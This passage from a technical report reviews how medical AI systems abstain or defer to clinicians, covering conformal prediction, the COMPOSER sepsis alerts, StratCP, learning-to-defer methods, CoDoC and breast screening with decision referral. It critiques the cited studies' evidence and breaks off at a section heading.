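If the new patient comes from the same population as the 19 held-out patients, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 18 is 18 in 20, or 90%. This guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a useless model meets it by returning both labels for most patients.

In conformal papers, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. This report calls that share the "capture rate", because it already uses "coverage" for the share of cases a classifier retains. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so a set misses it only when it is empty or holds just the wrong label. A 90% capture rate therefore limits wrong single-label answers to 10% of all patients. This caps coverage × selective risk in the whole-system identity, but not selective risk itself, the referral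 rate or the errors of whoever receives the referred patients.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, show that two models can meet the same cap on the error rate while differing widely in how often their single labels are wrong. One model gives 80% of patients a correct single label, 10% a wrong one and 10% both labels. The other gives 90% of patients both labels and the rest a wrong single label. Both have a capture rate of 90%, but selective risk, the error rate among patients given a single label, is 11% for the first model and 100% for the second.

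Real systems show a milder version of the same problem. In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026), models that used only the recordings had a capture target of 95%, but their single-label answers were correct only 83% to 84% of the time. Adding clinical information raised this to between 90% and 92%. Such figures can be consistent with the guarantee, because if only a third of people receive a single label, a 5% error rate among everyone becomes 15% among that third.

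The guarantee is also an average over patients. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. A capture rate of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would average just over 90%. In their test on seven kinds of skin lesion, the overall rate met its target, but only because the rate for ordinary moles was above it. The rates for every other kind, including melanoma, were below the target.

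Developers can correct this by computing a separate cut-off for each diagnosis or group of patients, a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group then needs enough held-out cases. With too few, the required rank exceeds the number of cases and the rule returns every label. A 90% target needs at least 9 cases per group, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999.

### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied the method to prostate cancer in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They trained an AI system on 6,951 biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial and used 837 others to set separate cut-offs for benign tissue and cancer. They tested it on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, and on 179 samples of unusual tissue that pathologists find hard to diagnose.

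| | Same laboratory and scanners | Unusual tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 794 | 179 |
| Errors when the AI decides every case | 14 | 44 |
| Errors with conformal prediction | 1 | 3 |
| Biopsies flagged for a pathologist | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
| Referrals per error averted, if pathologists make no mistakes | about 13 | about 3.5 |

On the ordinary biopsies, the AI alone missed 10 cancers and raised 4 false alarms. With referral to pathologists, the only remaining error was one missed cancer. Pathologists would review about 19 biopsies for each missed cancer prevented.

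No pathologist read the flagged biopsies as part of such a system, so the last row of the table is a lower bound. The figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 7% of the flagged ordinary biopsies, so referral would reduce errors only if pathologists did better than that. Olsson and colleagues cite a 2% error rate for pathologists in general. At that rate, averting one error would take about 18 referrals, but flagged biopsies may well be harder than average.

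The AI was wrong on about 29% of the flagged samples of unusual tissue, which leaves far more room for improvement. But the system cleared none of the 108 benign samples that resembled cancer. It flagged 106 and called the other 2 cancer.

Olsson and colleagues set the confidence level at 99.9%, which is stricter than their data could guarantee. They had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers for setting the cut-offs, so their procedure ruled out a label only when a new biopsy's score was more extreme than that of every held-out biopsy with that label. A new cancer has a 1 in 367 chance of being the most extreme, so the procedure could guarantee capturing about 99.7% of cancers. The observed result, 1 miss among 354 cancers, is close to that figure. Even this guarantee assumes that the biopsies are independent, although the 837 came from only 123 men.

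Grading the cancers was much harder than finding them. At an 80% confidence level, the system gave a single correct grade for only 37% of the cancers and returned several possible grades for 43%. Olsson and colleagues argue that several grades can reflect real ambiguity, because experienced pathologists also disagree. When 23 of them graded 87 other biopsies, the system's sets of possible grades at the same confidence level included 83% of the individual grades they assigned.

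Mehrtens and colleagues cite this study as a misuse of conformal prediction because the method does not control the error rate among single-label answers (the selective risk). They are right, but with separate cut-offs for each class, the method does cap the share of all cancers that the AI wrongly clears, which matters more to a screening programme. They also object, more practically, that the single-label cases are simply those on which the network was most confident. Olsson and colleagues compared their system only with an AI that had to decide every case, so their result does not show that conformal prediction finds errors better than an ordinary confidence threshold that refers the same 22% of cases.

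### An input check for sepsis alerts

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which estimates every hour whether a hospital patient is about to develop sepsis, a response to infection that damages the organs. COMPOSER uses conformal methods to find unfamiliar inputs.

COMPOSER first uses a neural network to condense the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to old measurements. It then compares this list with two reference collections from earlier patients, one from hours leading up to sepsis and one from hours without it. For each collection, it calculates the share of members that are at least as atypical as the new patient. If the share is 5% or less for both collections, COMPOSER labels the hour "indeterminate" and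 gives no risk score. Otherwise, it passes the patient's data to the sepsis predictor. This check catches erroneous readings, records with many missing values and unusual patients, but it lets through patients who resemble earlier ones and whose diagnosis is uncertain.

The usual guarantee does not apply to COMPOSER's 5% cut-off, because the developers chose the reference cases by how complete the data were and how well the model predicted them, rather than sampling arriving patients at random. In practice, COMPOSER withheld far more than 5% of its predictions.

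Shashikumar and colleagues developed and tested the system on records of 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units in two US health systems. It labelled roughly 20% of hours without sepsis and 8% of septic hours indeterminate. Because the system reassesses patients every hour, an indeterminate result often only delays a prediction. In the median cohort, 1.1% of septic patients had every relevant hour labelled indeterminate.

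False alarms were much rarer than with a simpler neural network. At the hospital system that supplied no training data, they fell by 85% in intensive care, from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient-hour, and by 78% in the emergency department. For a 20-bed intensive care unit, that means fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention, because COMPOSER also processed its inputs differently from the simpler network. In intensive care, COMPOSER withheld predictions for about a quarter of non-septic hours. If false alarms were spread evenly across non-septic hours, abstention would have removed only about a quarter of them. It could explain the whole 85% reduction only if most false alarms came from the rejected hours. Running COMPOSER with and without its input check would have shown how much abstention contributed.

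Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest ordering more laboratory tests in some cases. Unless staff are given such an instruction, COMPOSER abstains without deferring the decision.

### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments in San Diego in December 2022. When a patient's score passed a threshold, the nurse who opened the chart saw an alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes for 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with outcomes for 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

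The reported 17% relative fall in hospital deaths among patients with sepsis compares the observed death rate with a forecast. The rate was 10.3% before COMPOSER's launch and 9.5% after it, a relative fall of about 8%. A statistical model that accounted for season, patient volume, age and severity predicted a rate of 11.4% without COMPOSER. The gap between the predicted and observed rates is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), which corresponds to 22 lives over five months. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the forecast that the death rate would otherwise have risen.

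Care did improve in ways that could save lives. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose to 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. For just over half of the alerts, nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner.

But the study design cannot separate COMPOSER's effect from the effects of other changes. Both departments adopted COMPOSER at the same time, so there was no comparison group during those months. The hospitals also spent half a year preparing staff with training sessions and regular feedback. Deaths fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other.

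The alert may also have lowered the death rate without saving anyone, by adding milder cases to the count of septic patients. Patients counted as septic only if they had a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and the alert encouraged both. The number of septic patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, though winter infections could explain the increase. Average severity at diagnosis was the same in both periods, which counts against the idea that milder cases were added.

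Even if COMPOSER saved all 22 patients, the study does not show that abstention contributed, because no patients received alerts from the same model without the input check. Abstention may have helped by sparing nurses false alarms and making them more willing to act on the remaining alerts, but Boussina and colleagues did not test this. Even with the check, only about one alert in five was correct in earlier tests at the same alert setting. Boussina and colleagues also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. To measure the effect of abstention, a trial would have to assign similar departments, or alternating weeks, to COMPOSER with the check switched on or off.

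### Sending uncertain sepsis scores to a language model

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe a later version in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. It kept the input check and sent ambiguous cases, those with risk scores between 0.5 and 0.75, to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text). Scores above 0.75 triggered an alert directly.

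The language model adds information that the first model did not have by searching the patient's clinical notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or suspected bacterial infection. A separate calculator uses those signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pancreatitis. The system issues an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

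On past emergency visits from October to December 2023, which the researchers had not used to tune the system, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of septic patients detected stayed almost the same (72.9% before, 72.1% after). Results were similar on 754 visits monitored as they happened, where the share of correct alerts rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. Nurses never saw these alerts, so the study could not measure any effect on treatment.

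The scoring rule probably exaggerates the improvement. An alert counted as correct for a septic patient if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but it counted as false for a non-septic patient only if severe sepsis was ranked first. A non-septic patient with severe sepsis ranked third could therefore trigger an alert that the published rule would not count as false. Shashikumar and colleagues do not report the number of such alerts. However, two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of the alerts that did count as false and found a suspected bacterial infection in 31, so some of those alerts may still have been useful.

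### Capping errors among patients selected for action

Doctors who act on a model's answers need to know how often those answers are wrong, but ordinary conformal prediction does not control that error rate. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different procedure, which uses held-out cases to choose a confidence threshold so that, with a chosen probability, accuracy among the cases the model still answers stays above a stated level. The procedure needs a lot of data. On microscope images of lymph nodes, it could guarantee a higher accuracy when the held-out set was increased from 1,000 to 10,000 cases.

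*Act or Defer*, from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, describes StratCP, a two-stage method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among the patients selected for action. In simplified form, StratCP first uses labelled patients from the hospital that will use it to find how far the confidence cut-off can be lowered before too many selected predictions are wrong. If 4% of the labelled patients above one cut-off have a wrong prediction and 7% above a lower one do, a 5% limit allows only the higher cut-off.

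StratCP defers everyone else to a doctor, with a set of possible diagnoses for each patient. It sets the cut-off for including a diagnosis using only labelled patients whom it would also have deferred. Deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a cut-off based on all patients could leave out the true diagnosis too often. An optional step favours sets of related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of an eye disease, so that the doctor receives alternatives that call for similar follow-up.

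The researchers compared StratCP with standard conformal prediction, counting a single predicted label as a decision to act. With a 5% limit on the error rate, standard conformal prediction was wrong about 9.6% of the brain-tumour patients it selected as having a mutation in the IDH gene, compared with 4.6% for StratCP. Across 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit. StratCP selected an average of 119 patients with 4.8% wrong, while the standard method selected 98 with 4.0% wrong, so StratCP acted on more patients but made roughly two more errors.

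The difference was larger in a test that selected patients with a type of brain tumour who were likely to survive at least 18 months. StratCP selected about 37 patients on average, compared with 2 for the standard method, and 95.4% of its selections were correct. A second paper, *Act or Defer: Error-Controlled Decision Policies for EHR Foundation Models*, reports that StratCP also stayed within its error budgets on health records, with the largest gains for rarer and more serious conditions.

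The potential saving comes from tests that selected patients no longer need. Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* that diagnosing glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from the ordinary tissue slide alone would save $1,650 and 8.7 days of laboratory time per case. They plan to test StratCP in clinical trials.

A model can have a low false discovery rate and still miss disease. If 1% of people are ill, a model that declares everyone healthy is wrong about only 1% of them, well within a 5% limit on false discoveries, but it misses every ill person. A conformal cut-off set separately for ill people would prevent this by limiting the share of them whom the model wrongly clears. A screening programme would need both limits.

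### When new patients differ from the held-out ones

All these guarantees assume that new patients resemble the held-out ones. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on lymph-node images from three medical centres and applied them to two others, and the capture rate fell below its target. It also fell when they used images from the original centres but changed the proportions of healthy and cancerous tissue. A hospital can therefore lose the guarantee simply because a disease is more common there.

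The size of the loss varies widely. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (2026), a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer met its targets on both collections of tissue images tested. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026), which covers pancreatic cancer, four conformal methods with a 95% target had capture rates between 78% and 85% on patients from another study, even though one method included a correction for differences between the groups.

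*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports the most extreme failure. Five models for detecting kidney disease had capture rates of 80% to 98% on patients from the Indian hospital that supplied their training data. On 97 patients from Boston, the rates were 21% to 25%, against a target of 90%. The Boston test was a deliberate stress test, since kidney disease was much less common in that group and 7 of the models' 24 inputs were missing and were filled with typical values from the Indian data. Even so, the models did not refer every Boston patient. One gave a single label to every Boston patient and was wrong about 76% of them.

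New labelled cases from the local hospital can restore the guarantee, but referrals increase. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) tested networks on retinal scans from other sites. At one site, a network gave a single diagnosis for 95% of scans, but its sets of possible diagnoses included the true one for only 75%. After the researchers reset the cut-offs using a tenth of the site's scans, the sets included the true diagnosis for 95% of scans, but the share with a single diagnosis fell to 21%. A clinic that referred every scan without a single diagnosis would have to review almost four-fifths of them. Far fewer cases would need referral in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026), where resetting the cut-offs on 1,000 outside images brought the share of sets that included the true cell type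 to 94.6%, and only 6.4% of sets contained more than one type.

Hospitals may need far fewer cases to detect a problem than to correct it. Olsson and colleagues' prostate system also exceeded its error limits on images from a new scanner. They estimated that a statistical comparison with the held-out biopsies would reveal the change after 49 biopsies, or after 10 to 12 if the laboratory was also new.

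Such checks need to be done separately for each hospital. In a study by You and colleagues, three models predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 106,488 patients at 82 US hospitals. The researchers set separate cut-offs for patients with and without a particular measurement, such as a laboratory test that some hospitals order more often than others. When patients from all the test hospitals were pooled, the separate cut-offs brought capture rates closer to the 90% target for all three models. Within individual hospitals the improvement was smaller for every model, and for one model the separate cut-offs did slightly worse than a common one. Pooling can hide such failures because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one hospital has a capture rate of 80% and another of the same size has 100%, the average is 90%, but patients at the first hospital face twice the 10% error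 rate that the target allows.

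## Learning when a clinician will do better than the model

Confidence thresholds and conformal cut-offs do not depend on who receives a case, although clinicians often struggle with the same images as the model. Suppose a model and a radiologist each read three kinds of chest X-ray, 100 of each.

| X-rays | Model's errors | Radiologist's errors | Errors averted by referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 40 | 45 | −5 |
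| Partly hidden by the heart | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Clear | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Suppose the hospital can refer 100 cases to the radiologist. If it refers those where the model is least confident, it sends the blurred X-rays, and total errors rise from 68 to 73. Sending the X-rays partly hidden by the heart instead reduces errors to 48. Choosing well requires estimating the radiologist's accuracy as well as the model's. Methods that estimate both accuracies from past cases are called "learning to defer", which Madras and colleagues introduced.

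### The objective and the optimal rule

Learned deferral uses the whole-system identity as its training objective, with losses in place of error rates:

**total loss = model's loss on kept cases + clinician's loss on deferred cases**

Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to ordinary confidence-based rejection when the clinician's loss is the same on every case. A confidence threshold therefore suits the few clinicians who are equally reliable on every kind of case.

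Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule. Each case adds its own loss to the total, so the system should give every case to whoever is less likely to get it wrong:

**defer when P(clinician is right) ≥ P(model's most likely diagnosis is right)**

Both probabilities depend on the information the model has about the patient. If the patient has a 70% probability of disease, the model should defer if clinicians are right about 80% of similar patients, but decide itself if they are right about only 60%. When each referral carries a penalty of *c* and each error a penalty of 1, the model should defer only if the clinician's probability of being right exceeds its own by at least *c*. If the clinician is never wrong, this is Chow's rule. Where a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, the rule compares expected penalties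 instead of error probabilities.

A rule that lowers total error can still widen the gap in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier that wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as offensive more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. For a simulated human moderator, the gap was 3 points. When a rule based on separate confidence estimates divided the tweets between the classifier and the moderator, the gap grew to 44.9 points.

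### Training data and surrogate losses

Training a model to defer requires the input, the true diagnosis and a clinician's decision for each past case. The true diagnosis has to come from an independent source such as a biopsy. If the developers used the clinician's own diagnosis as the truth, the clinician would appear to be always right and the model would learn to defer every case.

The number of errors is also a poor guide for training a neural network. A tiny change to the network's weights usually leaves every decision unchanged, so the error count gives no hint of which way to adjust them. Developers instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the network beside the possible diagnoses and use the softmax function to convert all the outputs into shares. The loss for one training case is

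**−log(share of the true diagnosis) − log(share of "defer")**

where the "defer" term counts only if the clinician was right. They proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that its minimum gives the optimal rule if the network is flexible enough and the data are unlimited. At the minimum, each diagnosis has a share equal to its probability divided by one plus the clinician's probability of being right. The share of "defer" is the clinician's probability divided by the same amount. In the example with probabilities of 70% and 80%, the shares are 0.39 for "disease", 0.17 for "healthy" and 0.44 for "defer", so the network defers.

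The loss that Madras and colleagues used lacks this property. When Mozannar and Sontag tried their own version of it on everyday photographs, the network learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant. They proposed a replacement, but *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, a 2025 paper on the theory of these losses, points out that surrogates of this family can miss a perfect division of cases between classifier and expert even when the chosen type of model could achieve it.

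A simpler approach is to train the classifier first, then train another model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the expert's probability of being right with the classifier's. But the classifier then uses some of its capacity on cases the expert could handle. In 200 simulated problems where a simple model could not fit all the data, joint training beat this approach by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With a more capable network on photographs, the advantage shrank to about 1 point. It was larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler approach.

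### How CoDoC chooses when to defer

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a diagnostic AI, because regulators approve it in a fixed form and the manufacturer owns the code. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. CoDoC leaves the AI unchanged and uses only its score for each image.

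To set up CoDoC, the developers collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed outcome. They estimate how the scores are distributed in four groups, defined by whether the patient was ill and whether the clinician called the patient ill. They use these distributions to calculate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score. CoDoC then defers to clinicians in the score ranges where they do better.

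The size of that advantage depends on how the hospital weighs sensitivity against specificity. Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without. In one range of scores, the AI calls everyone ill, which catches 20 cancers and raises 980 false alarms. Clinicians caught 15 of those cancers and raised 100 false alarms. Deferring the whole range to clinicians would lower sensitivity by 5 percentage points and raise specificity by 8.8. CoDoC would defer these cases if the hospital gave sensitivity a weight below about 0.64 and specificity the rest.

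When there are few confirmed cancers, many cut-offs fit the past cases equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the four distributions before comparing them. Smoothing did almost the same as a direct search for the best cut-offs on large datasets, and better on a New York dataset with only 26 cancers available for setting them.

CoDoC uses only the score, so it treats two patients with the same score alike even if a clinician would do well on one and badly on the other. In the opening example, it could separate the blurred X-rays from those partly hidden by the heart only if their scores differed.

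### Breast cancer screening in simulation

The main test of CoDoC used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In England, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, at the same false-negative rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

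| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

The specificities in the table imply that false positives fell somewhat less, by about a fifth (from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer). That is still about 200 fewer false alarms, with about three more cancers found. The recall rate fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women.

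These results come from simulations on past data. When CoDoC deferred a woman's case, the simulation used the decision her readers had made years earlier. CoDoC therefore matched double reading for every deferred woman, and its whole improvement came from the roughly two-thirds of women whom the AI assessed alone. Like other simulations of such teams, this one assumes that deferral would not change how readers decide.

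Some of the other comparisons are less favourable than they sound. The researchers called a result "non-inferior" if the statistics ruled out a loss of 5 percentage points or more. That margin is very wide for a screening programme with a false-positive rate of 3.9%, because false alarms could more than double without exceeding it. When tuned for sensitivity, CoDoC found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms.

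In the table, the version that defers to one reader has higher specificity but lower sensitivity than double reading. In this group of women, it would mean about 100 fewer false alarms and 13 more missed cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this version as more accurate than double reading, but it is not a clear gain in accuracy. They also report that it needs only 15% of that reader's time, and a programme might accept the extra missed cancers for that reason.

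CoDoC also worked with an AI from another developer on 7,074 breast examinations in New York. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from their 84.5% to 90.9%, and halved the number of human reads. However, the test included only about 30 cancers and counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Cancers that the radiologists overlooked could therefore be missing from the data, which would make the radiologists' sensitivity look higher than it was.

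### Tuberculosis and the limit of score-based deferral

Dvijotham and colleagues then tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, using half to set the deferral ranges and half for testing. The X-ray determines who should have a sputum test, and the study treated that test's result as the correct diagnosis. Five commercial AI products and a group of radiologists had read the images independently.

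For three of the products, CoDoC reduced false positives by about 5% to 15% compared with the AI alone, without a significant loss of sensitivity, but radiologists had to read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. These figures imply that radiologists read at least 5 X-rays for each unnecessary sputum test avoided with the product whose false positives fell most, and at least 13 and 16 with the other two.

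The two most accurate products did not improve significantly. To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and chose them using the test answers. Even with this advantage, the combined system was barely more accurate than the AI alone, so no rule based on those products' scores could have gained much from deferring to these radiologists. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before paying for any referrals.

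### Methods that leave out the clinician

Some methods described as deferral never estimate how well the clinician would do. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained 50 networks for each diagnosis. They fed the networks' 50 probabilities and two measures of uncertainty into another small network, which either gave a diagnosis or deferred. For fluid around the lung, their method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for learned deferral without the uncertainty measures. Both methods scored 0.96 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, among the patients they did not defer.

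Methods with similar F1 scores can miss very different numbers of diagnoses. For collapsed lung, both methods reached 0.84 on retained patients, but the older one detected only 42% of the ill patients it kept, while the new one detected 85%. The extra network added little for heart attacks, where the new method deferred 49% of patients to reach an F1 of 0.90 and a plain uncertainty threshold deferred 51%.

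Liu and colleagues had no clinicians' decisions to train on, so they penalised every deferral equally. The proof by Madras and colleagues implies that their method is therefore a refined form of rejection, which cannot identify cases that clinicians also find hard. Liu and colleagues calculated their overall scores by assuming that clinicians diagnose every deferred patient correctly.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, try to improve the clinician's decision instead of predicting it. They trained a language model to read written MRI reports and identify narrowing of the spinal canal and nearby passages. The system defers the cases whose predicted probability is closest to one half, and gives the clinician a suggested answer with a reason for it and a reason against it.

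In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders judged the 30 most uncertain cases. They saw the guidance only when their first answer differed from the model's. All 20 became more accurate after seeing it, and on average they did better than the model. If specialists benefit too, guidance could make referral worthwhile in cases where an unaided clinician would do no better than the model. But specialists start with fewer errors to correct, and the pilot does not show how much they would gain.

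### Several experts and limited time

The optimal rule extends to several experts by sending each case to whoever is most likely to be right, after subtracting a penalty for consulting them. An expert who is worse overall can still be useful. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) paired a specialised text classifier with a general language model to find reports of harmful drug reactions. The language model had a much lower F1 (0.765 against 0.911) but missed fewer reactions. Sending it 7% of sentences raised the combined F1 to 0.928. A plain confidence threshold reached 0.921, and with only 500 test sentences the difference could be due to chance.

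If a clinician has time for only 50 cases a day, the hospital should refer the 50 where the clinician's review is expected to reduce harm the most, which may not be those where the model is least confident. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses past data to estimate each expert's errors, then assigns cases within each expert's workload limit. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead learns each expert's strengths while the system is running.

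A daily limit on referrals doesn't account for how many cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold that changes with the length of the queue. A case should join the queue only if the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra waiting it causes. Suppose an error costs 100 and a review costs 5. With no queue, the system should defer any case on which the model is less than 95% likely to be right. If another case would add 15 in waiting costs, the threshold falls to 80%.

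The system also has to learn how reliable the model is, but it finds out whether the model was right only on the cases it defers. If a few lucky early results make the model look reliable at some level of confidence, the system stops deferring cases at that level and never discovers the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautiously low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as expert answers accumulate. In tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue greatly reduced costs when experts worked too slowly to keep up, but made no difference when they answered each question before the next arrived.

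The analysis assumes experts are always right. A hospital would need to combine the queue-based threshold with estimates of each clinician's accuracy, which may fall as the queue grows.

### When the clinicians differ from those in the data

A learned deferral rule can do harm if the clinicians who receive the referrals are less accurate than those in the training data. Suppose the model is right on 80% of cases of a certain type, and the clinicians in the training data were right on 90%. Referring 100 of these cases should prevent 10 errors. If the clinicians at a new hospital are right on only 70%, the same referrals add 10 errors.

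CoDoC performed well despite moderate differences of this kind. Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to UK readers whose opinions were not used to set the ranges, and each reader's sensitivity, specificity or both improved. However, all the readers worked in the same national programme, so they probably had similar training and standards.

The researchers also tested the UK system at an American screening centre, where the AI was less accurate. After they reset the deferral ranges using local cases, CoDoC had a sensitivity of 56.9%, compared with 50.0% for the local radiologists, though the confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.4 to 13.2 percentage points. They report that as few as 40 local cases were enough to improve on both the AI and the radiologists. Forty unselected screening cases would usually include at most one cancer, so a hospital would have to seek out confirmed cancers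 to reset the ranges.

Developers who have only a small number of expert decisions can train a model to predict the rest. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 photographs and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when people make mistakes, and used its predictions in place of the missing labels. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for people alone. The approach with separately trained confidence estimates reached 95.1%, which is no better than sending every photograph to a person. Predicted labels may work less well in medicine, where clinicians' mistakes on rare diseases are important but scarce in the data.

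Even the same clinician's accuracy changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A model with a specificity of 78% would be worse than the radiologists at clearing healthy women in the early morning but better in the late morning. A deferral rule trained on the radiologists' average accuracy would not account for this change.

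Mou and colleagues add a memory of the expert's recent successes and failures to the deferral rule. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this method was more accurate than ordinary learned deferral, although the experts and their changes in accuracy were simulated. The method depends on learning fairly soon whether the expert was right. A hospital can check some false alarms within days or weeks, but identifying the cancers that readers had missed in the English mammography data took 39 months of follow-up.

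## Prospective evidence from breast cancer screening

CoDoC's mammogram results came from simulations. Other researchers have tested deferral during actual screening in Germany, Spain and Sweden, which comes closer to measuring whole-system error.

Germany, like England, uses double reading. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either is suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that at 12 German sites, about 118 of every 1,000 women had mammograms that went to a conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 turned out to have cancer. Radiologists therefore spend most of their reading time on women without cancer.

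Double reading still misses some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after a negative screen. It may have grown since the mammogram, or the readers may have overlooked it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. A study that counts only the cancers found at screening cannot show how many cancers the readers or the AI missed.

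### Decision referral with two thresholds

In decision referral, an AI scores each mammogram from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious) and sorts the exams using two thresholds. It tags exams below the lower threshold as normal. The radiologist reads exams between the thresholds as usual. For exams above the upper threshold, the radiologist first reads the exam without help, and if the radiologist calls it normal, a "safety net" warning appears with the suspicious area marked.

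Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated this arrangement on German screening records in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. In the main setting, they placed the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers in a tuning set scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of healthy women scored below it. They tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites that had supplied no training data.

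| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly tagged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Both, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, with more exams tagged normal | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| Both, with fewer exams tagged normal | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
| Both, with more warnings | 92.1% | 92.1% | 63.0% |

The AI alone was less accurate than a radiologist, but combining the two gave 2.6 percentage points more sensitivity and 1.0 more specificity than the radiologist alone. The combination worked because the AI performed better on the exams where it was confident, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.982 on those exams compared with 0.951 on all exams.

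The last three rows show that the two thresholds have opposite effects. Tagging more exams as normal lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, because nobody recalls a woman whose exam the AI has cleared. Issuing more warnings does the reverse. The improvement in sensitivity therefore came from the safety net, which caught more additional cancers than were missed because of the normal tag.

The simulation could not show that a double-reading programme would find more cancers. Its data included only cancers that the programme had already found, so a pair of readers would score 100% by definition. The cancers that the AI added to one radiologist's total were ones that the other radiologist had caught. The calculation also assumed that radiologists would accept every normal tag and every warning. Vara, which makes the AI, paid for the study.

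### Decision referral in German clinics

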